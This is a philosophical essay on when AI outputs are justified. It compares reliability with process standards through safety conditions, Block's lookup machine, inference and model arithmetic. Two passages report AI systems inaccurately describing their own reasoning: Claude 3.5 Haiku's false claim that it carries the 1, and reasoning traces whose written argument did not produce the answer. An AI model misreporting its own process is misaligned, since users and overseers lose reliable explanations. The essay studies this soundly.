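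Blamelessness also seems too easy to achieve. A man brainwashed by his captors may be blameless too, yet the victim's beliefs seem better than his. Lyons helps explain the difference by suggesting that many of the victim's inferences are conditionally reliable, meaning that they would mostly lead to truths if she started from truths. When she seems to see dark clouds and infers that it will rain, there is nothing wrong with the inference. On this explanation, reasoning is still valuable for its tendency to produce true beliefs. But the explanation doesn't cover her belief that there are clouds, because she didn't infer it from anything.

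### Success through competence

Virtue reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa focus on the thinker's abilities rather than on processes. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. He holds that a person knows something if their belief is correct because they exercised a competence.

This explains some cases of lucky success. Suppose a man's colleague Nogot gives him misleading evidence of owning a Ford, and the man concludes that someone in his office owns one. His belief is true because another colleague, Havit, does own a Ford. The man's competence at weighing evidence explains why he has the belief, but not why it is true. Similarly, when Cleo copies another pupil's answer to 16/64, the answer is correct because of that pupil's competence at fractions, so Cleo deserves little credit for it.

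Sosa also replies to the demon problem. He says the victim's beliefs are "adroit", because the way she forms them would be reliable in a less hostile environment, but not "apt", because it is unreliable where she is. Goldman doubted that ordinary people make either judgement when they call a belief justified.

It is less clear that virtue reliabilism supports the process standard. If a competence is just a reliable way of getting the right answer, a heuristic that reliably works is a competence, and the theory turns back into process reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one side of a dilemma. If virtue reliabilists instead appeal to a person's general tendency to be right, they can't explain why a particular belief is justified, since someone who is usually careless can still work out one answer carefully.

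The barn facade case is also a problem for Sosa's theory. Henry's belief that he sees a barn is correct because he has good eyesight, so on Sosa's theory he seems to know that it is a barn, but many people think he doesn't. Duncan Pritchard adds a separate requirement that the belief must be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Henry's belief isn't safe because he could easily have looked at a facade instead.

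### The Blue Bus

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) applies the safety condition to AI. He argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that users of even a very reliable algorithm may not be in that position.

Some models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays have picked up irrelevant features, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Suppose one such model is reliable overall but relies partly on that space. Its correct diagnoses then depend partly on luck in how the patient stood. Vandenburgh compares this with the stopped clock but notes that reading clocks is a good way to tell the time and the man was unlucky to come across a broken one, whereas the X-ray model's dependence on luck is part of the model itself.

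Vandenburgh therefore thinks some models are more like the Blue Bus case, a standard puzzle about evidence in court. A bus causes a crash, and nobody saw whose bus it was. The Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. If all the companies drive equally well, a court that always blamed Blue Bus would be right about 80% of the time. Yet most people think this statistic isn't enough to hold the company liable, or even to stop looking for witnesses. He argues that nobody can know from the statistic alone that Blue Bus caused the crash, because another company's bus could easily have caused it and the court would still have blamed Blue Bus.

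A medical model can achieve high accuracy without detecting a single case of a disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, a model that never diagnoses it is right about 98% of them. Among 10,000 patients, it gives 9,800 correct answers and misses all 200 who are ill.

Safety doesn't fully explain the Blue Bus case, though. Suppose that in another city two companies each run half the buses, and a witness who identifies the company correctly 80% of the time says the bus was blue. Courts are usually more willing to rely on a witness than on a bare statistic, but her statement could easily have been false too. She differs from the statistic because she probably wouldn't have said the bus was blue if it had been another colour. That is closer to Nozick's sensitivity condition than to safety.

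There are also practical reasons not to blame Blue Bus. If courts always blamed it, the company would pay for every unwitnessed crash in the city, including the 20% or so that its competitors caused, and the competitors would have less reason to drive carefully. These reasons concern the consequences of a legal rule and would apply even if nobody cared about knowledge.

Knowledge matters in Vandenburgh's argument because he thinks people should not believe something, or act on it, unless they know it. By "trust" he means accepting an answer without further inquiry, which many users of AI systems don't have to do. A doctor can treat a 90% chance of disease as a reason to order another test without believing that the patient is ill. For such uses, it may be enough that the model is reliable and the doctor knows how reliable it is.

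### How close is a nearby possibility?

The safety condition depends on which possibilities count as nearby. We could define a distance $d(w, w')$ between two situations and require the belief to be true in every situation within $\epsilon$ of the actual one where the person still holds it. But Vandenburgh points out that the obvious mathematical distance between inputs doesn't work for images. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel may change, although the situation is nearly the same. And if a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the image is identical to the sick patient's, although the situation is very different.

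Vandenburgh therefore also considers how probable a possibility is. Suppose a model flags every COVID-19 patient but also flags every patient with SARS, a related disease. At one hospital, it flags 200 patients with COVID-19 and one with SARS, so about 0.5% of its positive results are wrong. At another, it flags 200 with COVID-19 and 50 with SARS, so 20% are wrong. Vandenburgh would say that even the correct diagnoses at the second hospital are unsafe, since each of those patients could easily have had SARS. At the first hospital, SARS is too rare to be a nearby possibility.

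A reliabilist who measured the model separately at each hospital would reach much the same conclusion, because the model's positive results are right 99.5% of the time at one and 80% at the other. So in this case safety adds little to a careful measure of reliability.

Vandenburgh reaches the opposite verdict in another example, where a model distinguishes gulls from warblers by checking for water in the background. This could be very reliable in the real world, but he says it is unsafe because the model would call a warbler a gull if we put one in front of the same water. It is hard to see why a rare warbler beside water is a nearby possibility if a rare SARS patient is a distant one. A shortcut that almost always works can be safe if both are distant, but very few medical tests would be safe if both are nearby.

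The safety condition also needs adjusting for mathematics, because a belief like Ana's about 16/64 can't be false and so would always count as safe. To explain what is wrong with her answer, we have to ask what crossing out digits would have given for a similar question.

### A model that uses an irrelevant feature

Vandenburgh gives a small example that separates safety from the demand for a proper mechanism. A model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each of which is 0 or 1. Its task is to say what $x$ is, so $y$ is irrelevant. The model calculates

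$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and reports that $x = 1$ if $z$ is greater than 0.5. Otherwise it reports that $x = 0$. There are only four possible inputs:

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Model's report | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $x = 0$ | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $x = 0$ | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $x = 1$ | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | $x = 1$ | Yes |

The model is always right, but when both inputs are 1, the irrelevant $y$ contributes 0.3 of the total of 1.3. A method for explaining the model's output could reasonably list $y$ as a factor, so someone who requires a model to use only relevant features would say this one gets the right answer partly for the wrong reason. The model still meets the safety condition, because changing $y$ never changes the report. Vandenburgh concludes that evidence of a model using the wrong feature suggests that something may be wrong but doesn't prove it.

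The sign would be correct if the model instead calculated $z = x + 0.6y$. The input $x = 0$, $y = 1$ would then give 0.6, and the model would wrongly report that $x = 1$. If that input came up once in a thousand cases, the model would still be 99.9% accurate. Both formulas use $y$, but $y$ can change the answer only in the second.

The original model could give wrong answers if $x$ didn't always arrive as exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a faulty sensor turns a 0 into 0.4. If $y$ is 0, $z$ is 0.4 and the report is still correct, but if $y$ is 1, $z$ is 0.52 and the report is wrong. The model could also fail if $y$ took a value that the designers didn't expect. With $x = 1$ and $y = -2$, $z$ falls to 0.4 and the model reports that $x = 0$. Finally, another program might use $z$ as a measure of confidence and treat 1.3 as more certain than 1, although the model is equally right in both cases.

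All these complaints are about mistakes that using $y$ could cause. If we rule out those mistakes by supposing that the inputs are always exactly 0 or 1 and that nobody uses $z$ for anything else, it is hard to find another complaint, except that the model does an unnecessary multiplication. This suggests that people who demand the right features mostly want counterfactual success, meaning right answers in situations that might have arisen as well as in those that did. The X-ray models fit this explanation. People object to their use of marks and borders because those features can change while the patient's lungs stay the same.

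A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this if reliability covers possible situations as well as actual ones. To show that the process matters beyond its reliability, a critic has to describe a system that succeeds in all the relevant possible situations and still lacks something.

### A conversation stored in advance

The philosopher Ned Block tried to describe such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers list every possible typed conversation that lasts up to an hour, keep the ones in which one side always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It can answer any question as an intelligent person would, but only by looking up stored replies.

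Block thought the machine obviously has no intelligence. He therefore accepted psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He holds that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. If so, intelligence requires more than counterfactual success. His argument rules out only one kind of processing, so more than one other kind could still be intelligent.

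Nobody could build the machine, because 26 letters and a space allow $27^{100}$, or about $10^{143}$, possible messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system that converses well about almost anything must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Success on a wide range of new questions is thus good evidence against pure memorization, but it doesn't refute Block, whose argument is about what intelligence is.

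In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but argued that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that we needn't consider its internal processes. He compares it with a man who courts a woman by reciting romantic poetry that another man whispers to him. The comparison is good, but it may help Block. The woman hears the same words whether or not her suitor thought of them, so she has to find out where they came from to discover what is wrong.

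Even if Block is right about intelligence, the machine's answers may still be reasonable to rely on. Ben's table of fractions is a tiny version of the machine, and on the reliabilist view his answers are justified. A user who knew that the machine's stored replies were accurate would also be justified in believing them. Block's example gives a reason not to credit the machine with working anything out, but that matters much more for judging the system than for deciding whether to believe its answers.

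### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012, in print 2014) proposes a stricter requirement for good reasoning. Suppose a woman believes that it rained last night, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. She concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian argues that this is an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the taking condition.

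Without the taking condition, too much would count as inference. A man who believes it has rained might remember his mother complaining about wet streets, and the memory might make him believe that the streets are wet now. His first belief caused the second, but he didn't infer one from the other. He may well be right, and if the memory comes back only when it has rained, he could be right in every nearby situation too. So the taking condition describes something about how a belief was reached that success in nearby situations does not.

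Wright (2012) objects that inferring does not always end in a belief. People also draw inferences from suppositions, or from claims they think are false, to see whether the consequences are absurd. A definition of inference should allow for this, but these reasoners could still be taking one claim to support another.

It is harder to say what "taking" consists of. If it is a further belief, that these premises support this conclusion, then the woman seems to need another inference to get from that belief and her premises to the conclusion, and then another for that one. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a story in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles for one more premise. People also don't seem to have such beliefs most of the time. In later work, Boghossian discusses quick, effortless inferences like the one about the rain, in which the conclusion comes automatically and there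 seems to be no state of taking. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that we don't need the condition and that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, offer a less demanding version. They think inference is, at its core, a transition between thought-like representations that follows a rule built into the mind's architecture. Following such a rule is enough for implicit taking, so the thinker doesn't need a separate belief about what supports what.

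The demanding version of the condition therefore excludes many ordinary human inferences, while the relaxed version might admit some computer models. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B uses addition to answer a question about months, each step uses the result of the previous one. It is an open question whether the model's activations are the right kind of representation, but researchers can reasonably describe what they found as a rule that guides the steps.

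The second half of the condition, that the thinker must draw the conclusion because of the support, is easier to apply to AI. A model might write a valid argument ending in "therefore" even though changing the argument wouldn't have changed its answer. Experiments have found such steps in reasoning traces. Whatever "taking" turns out to be, the model didn't then reach its answer through that argument.

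### Do people have the justification that language models lack?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024, online December 2025) argues that language models may be reliable but lack reflective justification. Someone with reflective justification has access to the reasons for a belief and understands why they support it. According to Hila, language models lack this access and only pass on information that people have already reasoned through.

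Hila's example is the existence of transfinite numbers, which are larger than every finite number. Only people who understand the proof can fully justify believing that these numbers exist, and everyone else defers to them.

Most of what people believe would fail this standard. Few of us could prove that transfinite numbers exist, explain how anyone measured the age of the Earth, or check the calculations for a bridge before driving over it. Hila accepts this, and writes that people give up reflective standards for "the vast majority of their knowledge". Drivers rely on engineers, who may rely on equations they learned without working through the reasons for them. People also cannot observe from the inside how their visual system produces colours, although scientists can study the process from outside.

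Hila's solution is to treat justification as something a community achieves together. Someone must examine the reasons for a claim, and others can then rely on it if they monitor how trustworthy their sources are. But if a person can usefully pass on a claim without understanding the reasons for it, a language model should be able to as well. The argument then shows at most that models can't examine the reasons themselves.

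OpenAI's model produced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture that nobody had worked out before, so it is hard to describe the model as passing on what people had already reasoned through. Hila could reply that the result became knowledge only when mathematicians understood the proof. That may be true of reflective knowledge, but computers also checked the logical steps of two versions of the proof in Lean, and nobody thinks that a proof checker reflects on its reasons.

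People also have less access to their own reasons than they think. In a 2010 experiment by Lars Hall and colleagues, shoppers tasted two jams and said which they preferred. The researchers then secretly gave them the other jam to taste again and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the shoppers didn't notice the switch and explained why they liked a jam they had just rejected. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds is similar. If false explanations like these ruled out justified belief, people would lack it too.

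A smaller difference may remain. When people learn that one of their methods is faulty, they can often stop using it, and this is part of how human knowledge improves. Hila's main practical concern is that people will lose this habit if they rely on language models for answers, and that the well-examined knowledge that models learn from will stop growing. A reliabilist can share this concern, since models that learn from poorer sources would probably become less reliable.

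### When the answer decides what happens to someone

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept reliabilism as an account of when to believe a model. They compare a well-trained model with an expert birdwatcher who recognizes a pink-spotted flycatcher at a glance but can't explain exactly how. They say demands for an explanation of the model's inner workings "may be misplaced" if the only purpose is to justify believing its output.

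Smart and colleagues think decisions about people are different. Their main example is COMPAS, which scores prisoners on how likely they are to commit another crime. Officials then use the score in deciding whether to release them. Smart and colleagues argue that morally justifying such a decision takes more than accuracy. The person must be able to challenge it, for instance by pointing out circumstances the score ignores, and some human must be answerable for it. A reliable score provides neither, so they recommend a moral "wrapper", a set of human procedures around the model that makes both possible.

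This argument is persuasive, but it is mostly about how institutions use a model rather than how the model reaches its answers. A court could let prisoners challenge a score that nobody fully understands, or refuse to hear challenges to a simple one-page formula. Smart and colleagues also complain that a score can describe a group of 10,000 prisoners but can't explain why one of them is likely to be arrested again. That is true of most predictions about people, including those that judges make from experience.

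How a system reached a decision matters more once someone challenges it. A prisoner who learns that his score relied on the conviction of someone else with the same name can ask for a correction. If he doesn't know which facts the system used, he may not know what to contest, even if the system is right about most prisoners.

People also object to some features even when they predict well. Suppose a score uses the neighbourhood where a prisoner lived, and the police patrol some neighbourhoods much more than others. Former prisoners from heavily patrolled neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested again, partly because more officers are there. The score could predict arrests accurately in every situation that might easily arise. It would be less accurate about crime, which is what the officials want to predict, so part of the objection is still about error. But many people would think it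 unfair to keep someone in prison longer because of where he lived, however accurate the prediction was.

Vandenburgh's formula illustrates this objection. Let $x$ be 1 if a prisoner has a record of serious violence, and let $y$ be 1 if he belongs to a particular ethnic group. If officials see only the final report, every prisoner gets the same result he would have got in the other group. If they see $z$ and treat it as a risk score, violent prisoners from one group get 1.3 and other violent prisoners get 1, so the first group may spend longer in prison for no good reason. Most people would object strongly to this second use. Some would also object to the first, because they think ethnicity should play no part in the calculation even if it can't affect the outcome. They object to the process itself, so no improvement in the model's answers would satisfy them.

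## Must the right process be the human one?

Anyone who judges a process needs a standard for it, and the obvious one is how a competent person would do the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 seems odd largely because no school teaches it. That may be a poor reason to think less of the method, and the way people add small numbers isn't very tidy either.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

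Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a bias they call mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist treats any substantive difference between a model's strategy and the human one as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality, and so denies that the model is competent even if it does at least as well as the average person.

Their example is addition. If a model has learned a general algorithm for adding that differs somewhat from the one people use, the difference alone doesn't show that the model can't really add. They argue that what matters is whether it has learned "a robust, generalizable strategy", and a model could outperform people with a method that no person would use. The small network that adds on a cycle of 113 comes close to this, since it adds angles, which nobody does in their head.

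An unfamiliar method can still be a reason for caution, since people know much more about where familiar methods fail. But it is a mistake to be cautious without also checking how the method handles new inputs.

People are the only undisputed example of a system that thinks with language, so one might object that they are the only standard available. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat these abilities as a template for the search. Researchers can revise the template as they learn how models work, and a model doesn't have to match it.

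Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model relying on a giant lookup table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not apply its stored answers to new sums. So they still think competence depends on the process, but they don't require that process to be human.

Millière and Rathkopf's reason for rejecting Ben's table of fractions works only if there are new sums to get wrong, and within the table's range there are none. But they also tie competence to the generality and flexibility of a system's computations, and Dov's method for reducing fractions is general in that sense, unlike Ben's table. If generality just meant giving right answers over a wide range, this would be the reliability standard again, and Block's machine with its stored conversations would pass.

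By this test, the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B is better than a lookup table, because a single rule covers cases that would take up thousands of entries in a table. But the model still gets some small sums wrong, and nobody has shown that the same neurons handle numbers too long for a single token. The test sets no threshold, so the model is probably best described as fairly competent at adding small numbers, but not at addition in general.

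Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that every failure shows a lack of competence. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and a competent model may fail because of an irrelevant demand in the question, too little computation, or interference from another mechanism. They don't count a failure against a model's competence if its cause lies outside the parts that explain the model's successes. Llama3-8B's remaining mistakes don't fit this description well. They seem to come from the same kinds of heuristic neurons as its right answers, so they are probably failures of the method itself.

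### How adults do small sums

Adults can add 5 and 7 in several ways, according to *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (2017). They can retrieve 12 from memory, break the problem into easier ones (such as 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12), or count up seven from 5.

People seem to answer most easy arithmetic problems from memory. In *Give or Take* (2025), people reported retrieving about 63% of their answers to addition problems, counting for 24% and transforming the problem into an easier one for 10%. The figures for subtraction were almost the same. The paper cites earlier studies in which people reported retrieval for 71% of one-digit problems and 57% of two-digit sums. So retrieval, the most common human method for easy sums, is also the method Ben uses for fractions.

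That is what people report, but Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, argue that adults may add numbers from 1 to 4 by counting so fast that they don't notice. Part of their evidence is how long people take to answer. When people add 1 to a very small number, they take about 28 milliseconds longer for each increase in that number, as one would expect if they were stepping along a mental number line. For somewhat larger numbers, the increase is only about 7 milliseconds.

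Defenders of retrieval argue instead that stored answers interfere with each other more as the numbers grow. They also treat sums of 9 and 10 as special cases that people find unusually easy. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that the interference theory predicts a similar slowdown for the other small sums, and the data don't show one. The dispute remains open, but the data at least fit poorly with the view that adults simply remember the answers.

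Asking people won't settle whether they remember a sum or count very fast, because the two would probably feel the same. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) notes that self-reports can show effortful calculation becoming rarer with practice, but not whether memory or automatic counting has replaced it. Someone who says "I just knew it" about 3 + 4 may therefore be wrong about their own method. The shoppers made a similar mistake when they explained why they preferred a jam they had rejected, as did Claude when it claimed to carry the 1.

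Irrelevant features of a problem affect people's methods too. In an experiment described in Metcalfe's (2010) doctoral thesis, people practised sums written in words, such as "three + four" and "six + nine". They then reported retrieving answers from memory more often for unpractised sums that used the same words, such as "four + six". The familiar words seem to have influenced the method people used, although they have no bearing on which method suits the sum.

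### Would people pass the same test?

A standard that rejected every answer reached by memory or a rough rule would reject much of human arithmetic. It would also reject the shortcuts that, according to research on ecological rationality, sometimes beat more thorough methods.

People reason imperfectly in logic as well as in arithmetic. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, review evidence that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Language models show the same bias. In a 2024 study that Millière and Buckner cite, models also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer.

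In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) tested people and models on everyday situations. The models sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Other times they misconstrued the situation, often as people do, and made what looked like catastrophic mistakes. This also casts some doubt on tests of human understanding, because if a model can pass such a test by using surface associations, a person who passes may have used them too.

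Still, people and models may not be in the same position. An adult who recalls that 7 + 8 = 15 and then doubts it can count on their fingers or write the sum down, so they have a general method as well as a remembered answer. That method also relies on memory, since adding in columns on paper requires knowing what each pair of digits adds up to. People also seemed to give fewer unintended rules than the models on the ConceptARC puzzles, though that comparison is uncertain.

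People's mistakes are also easier to anticipate than a language model's. People are slower and make more mistakes with larger numbers, so an employer who has seen a clerk add 347 and 285 correctly can be fairly confident that the clerk will get 34 + 28 right. Llama-3-8B multiplies much better in computer code than in plain digits, which few teachers would expect of a pupil.

Checking also works differently for people and models. If two clerks each get 1% of sums wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about one sum in 10,000 ($0.01 \times 0.01$). Two copies of one model that always choose the highest-scoring token will make exactly the same mistakes, so checking one against the other catches none of them.

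These differences justify asking for more evidence about a model than about a clerk, but not a different standard for adding properly. They can also favour the model. Researchers can predict which sums Quirke and Barez's one-layer network will get wrong more precisely than most teachers can for any of their pupils.

Some comparisons treat people and models unequally without good reason. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

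A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to judge. Models that could continue patterns in the normal alphabet did worse when researchers shuffled it, and some took this as a failure of analogical reasoning. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the alphabet. If trouble with counting explains the models' lower scores, the test measured counting as well as analogy, though the result still matters to a user who needs both skills.

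### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a way to judge a process without asking whether humans use it. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three levels of understanding by how a model organizes information internally.

The lowest level, conceptual understanding, requires an internal feature that connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge, so the feature influences what the model writes.

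State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, like the bridge being in San Francisco. It can also track changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. The highest level, principled understanding, requires a compact circuit that replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that adds numbers modulo 113, which reaches this level although its method is nothing like the human one.

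A single model can work at all these levels and also contain crude heuristics and memorized text. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other. They cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues that supports this picture for whole models. The team identified weights that have little effect on a model's average performance across many inputs. Removing them suppressed the model's ability to recite memorized text and answer factual questions from memory. Its ability to reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text mostly survived.

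The boundary between the levels is less clear for arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz describe ordinary addition in language models as a "bag of tricks" made up of range and remainder mechanisms. But the small network they place at the top level also combines five dials, none of which is precise enough alone, and they note the resemblance. The difference seems to be one of degree, in that the small network's parts all follow one scheme and cover every input.

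Beckmann and Queloz also think the mix of mechanisms makes models harder to trust, because a worse circuit can outweigh a good one. In one example, a model had a circuit that handled the form of logical arguments correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises about apples than a valid argument that apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to the content. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use heuristics too, but say people can override them and can look for a few principles that explain many facts.

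This contrast is real but makes people look somewhat better than they are. It describes a scientist at work better than a shopper adding up prices, and believable conclusions mislead people in much the same kind of argument. Even so, a user can ask a person to slow down and use the proper method, and can often see whether the person did, but it is harder to be sure that a model has switched to its better circuit.

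### Two views of what counts as reasoning

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (November 2025), Bertram Højer argues that researchers should stop describing language models as reasoning. Standard definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically, and he doesn't think this fits what the models compute. He treats a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far, up to some maximum length, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Training makes these probabilities match the data but doesn't force the model to obey any rule of logic, so output that looks logical reflects regularities in the data.

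Højer suggests measuring how stable these regularities are. Let $x$ be a prompt and $t(x)$ a rewording that leaves its logic unchanged. The model is approximately stable if

$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of next tokens. If a model gives 158 a probability of 0.9 after "226 - 68 =" and 0.7 after the same problem in words, $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 0.2. A second measure, $\delta$, records how far the model falls short of certainty when a conclusion follows by a rule of logic. Højer would call all this "inference", a term that statistics already defines and that carries fewer psychological associations.

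The measures are useful, but the argument from Markov kernels doesn't show how a system reaches its answers. A pocket calculator also takes an input of limited length and returns an output. We could describe it as a kernel that gives one answer a probability of 1, but we couldn't learn from that description whether it carries digits when it adds. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict the next one.

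Some evidence also counts against Højer's claim that the models' logic can only be the logic of their data. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment in which a network learned to trace variables through short programs, such as finding $c$ when $a = 7$, $b = a$ and $c = b$. The network started with shallow heuristics and later developed a mechanism that followed the chain whatever the variables and values were. This shows that networks of this type can learn a general rule when they train on a suitable task, though not that general language models apply such rules consistently.

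Two months after Højer, Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie took almost the opposite position in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026). They understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think behaviour alone can be enough for this. In their view, a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects itself does what a person does when thinking a problem through. They would ask whether its reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like".

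They also point out that people learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and often use shortcuts without understanding the principles behind them. They still think the models lack common sense, are easily thrown off, and can carry one wrong step through to the final answer.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity", and a critic would deny that a model has any. It also relies on the written steps, although experiments with incorrect reasoning traces suggest that the meaning of those steps can matter less than it appears. It hardly applies to a model that completes "226 - 68 =" with a single token, because that model writes no steps.

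Højer disagrees with Kempt and Lavie less about how models behave than about what "reasoning" means. All three accept that models imitate patterns in human text and sometimes fail in ways that a careful reasoner would not. Millière and Buckner conclude that whether models reason depends partly on the definition. The case for models is weak if reasoning requires a thinker to take the premises as support for the conclusion, as Boghossian holds. But if reasoning only requires general procedures that respond to the structure of a problem, the evidence that models reason is increasingly suggestive. Checking whether an answer such as 158 is correct doesn't require settling which definition is right.

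### A calculator and a model that adds by heuristics

Three process standards have come up: a proper process might have to be human-like, general, or based only on relevant features. Here is how an ordinary eight-digit calculator and Llama3-8B, answering in one token, do on each of them:

| Standard | Calculator | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Resembles written addition, not mental arithmetic | Partly resembles mental arithmetic |
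| Generality | Passes, up to the size of its display | Passes in part |
| Only relevant features | Passes | Mostly passes |

A calculator passes carries from one place to the next, much as people do on paper. But it doesn't remember that 5 + 7 is 12 or count up from 5, as an adult does mentally. The model's mixture of approximate sizes and last digits is arguably closer to mental arithmetic, so a standard based on that comparison could rank the model above the calculator, even though the calculator makes no mistakes. Requiring human-likeness also rules out adding by angles, and it could allow a method with typical human errors. Familiar methods are easier for people to check and take over, so human-likeness is useful in some jobs, but adding properly doesn't require it.

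Generality is a more sensible test. The calculator applies the same steps to every pair of numbers it accepts, and its designers could add a ninth digit by repeating a small part of the circuit. It can't display the answer to 99,999,999 + 1, but it normally shows an error instead of a wrong number. Each of the model's rules also applies to many sums, but the rules don't always combine to give the right answer, and nothing warns the user when they fail. Ben's table fails the generality test, while the Pizza method passes even though no person uses it. An adult who could only recite memorized sums would also fail, but one who can count or write the sum down when memory fails would pass.

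Requiring a process to use only relevant features is a different standard. The calculator's answer depends only on which keys the user presses. The model's heuristics respond mostly to the numbers, but its accuracy changes with the format, so the format must have some influence. The standard rules out the X-ray models that used the letters in the corner. Applied strictly, it also rules out Vandenburgh's formula with the harmless $y$, even though the formula is never wrong, and the people in Metcalfe's experiment, whose choice of method depended on familiar words. But it allows Ana's nonsensical crossing-out, which uses only the digits of the fraction.
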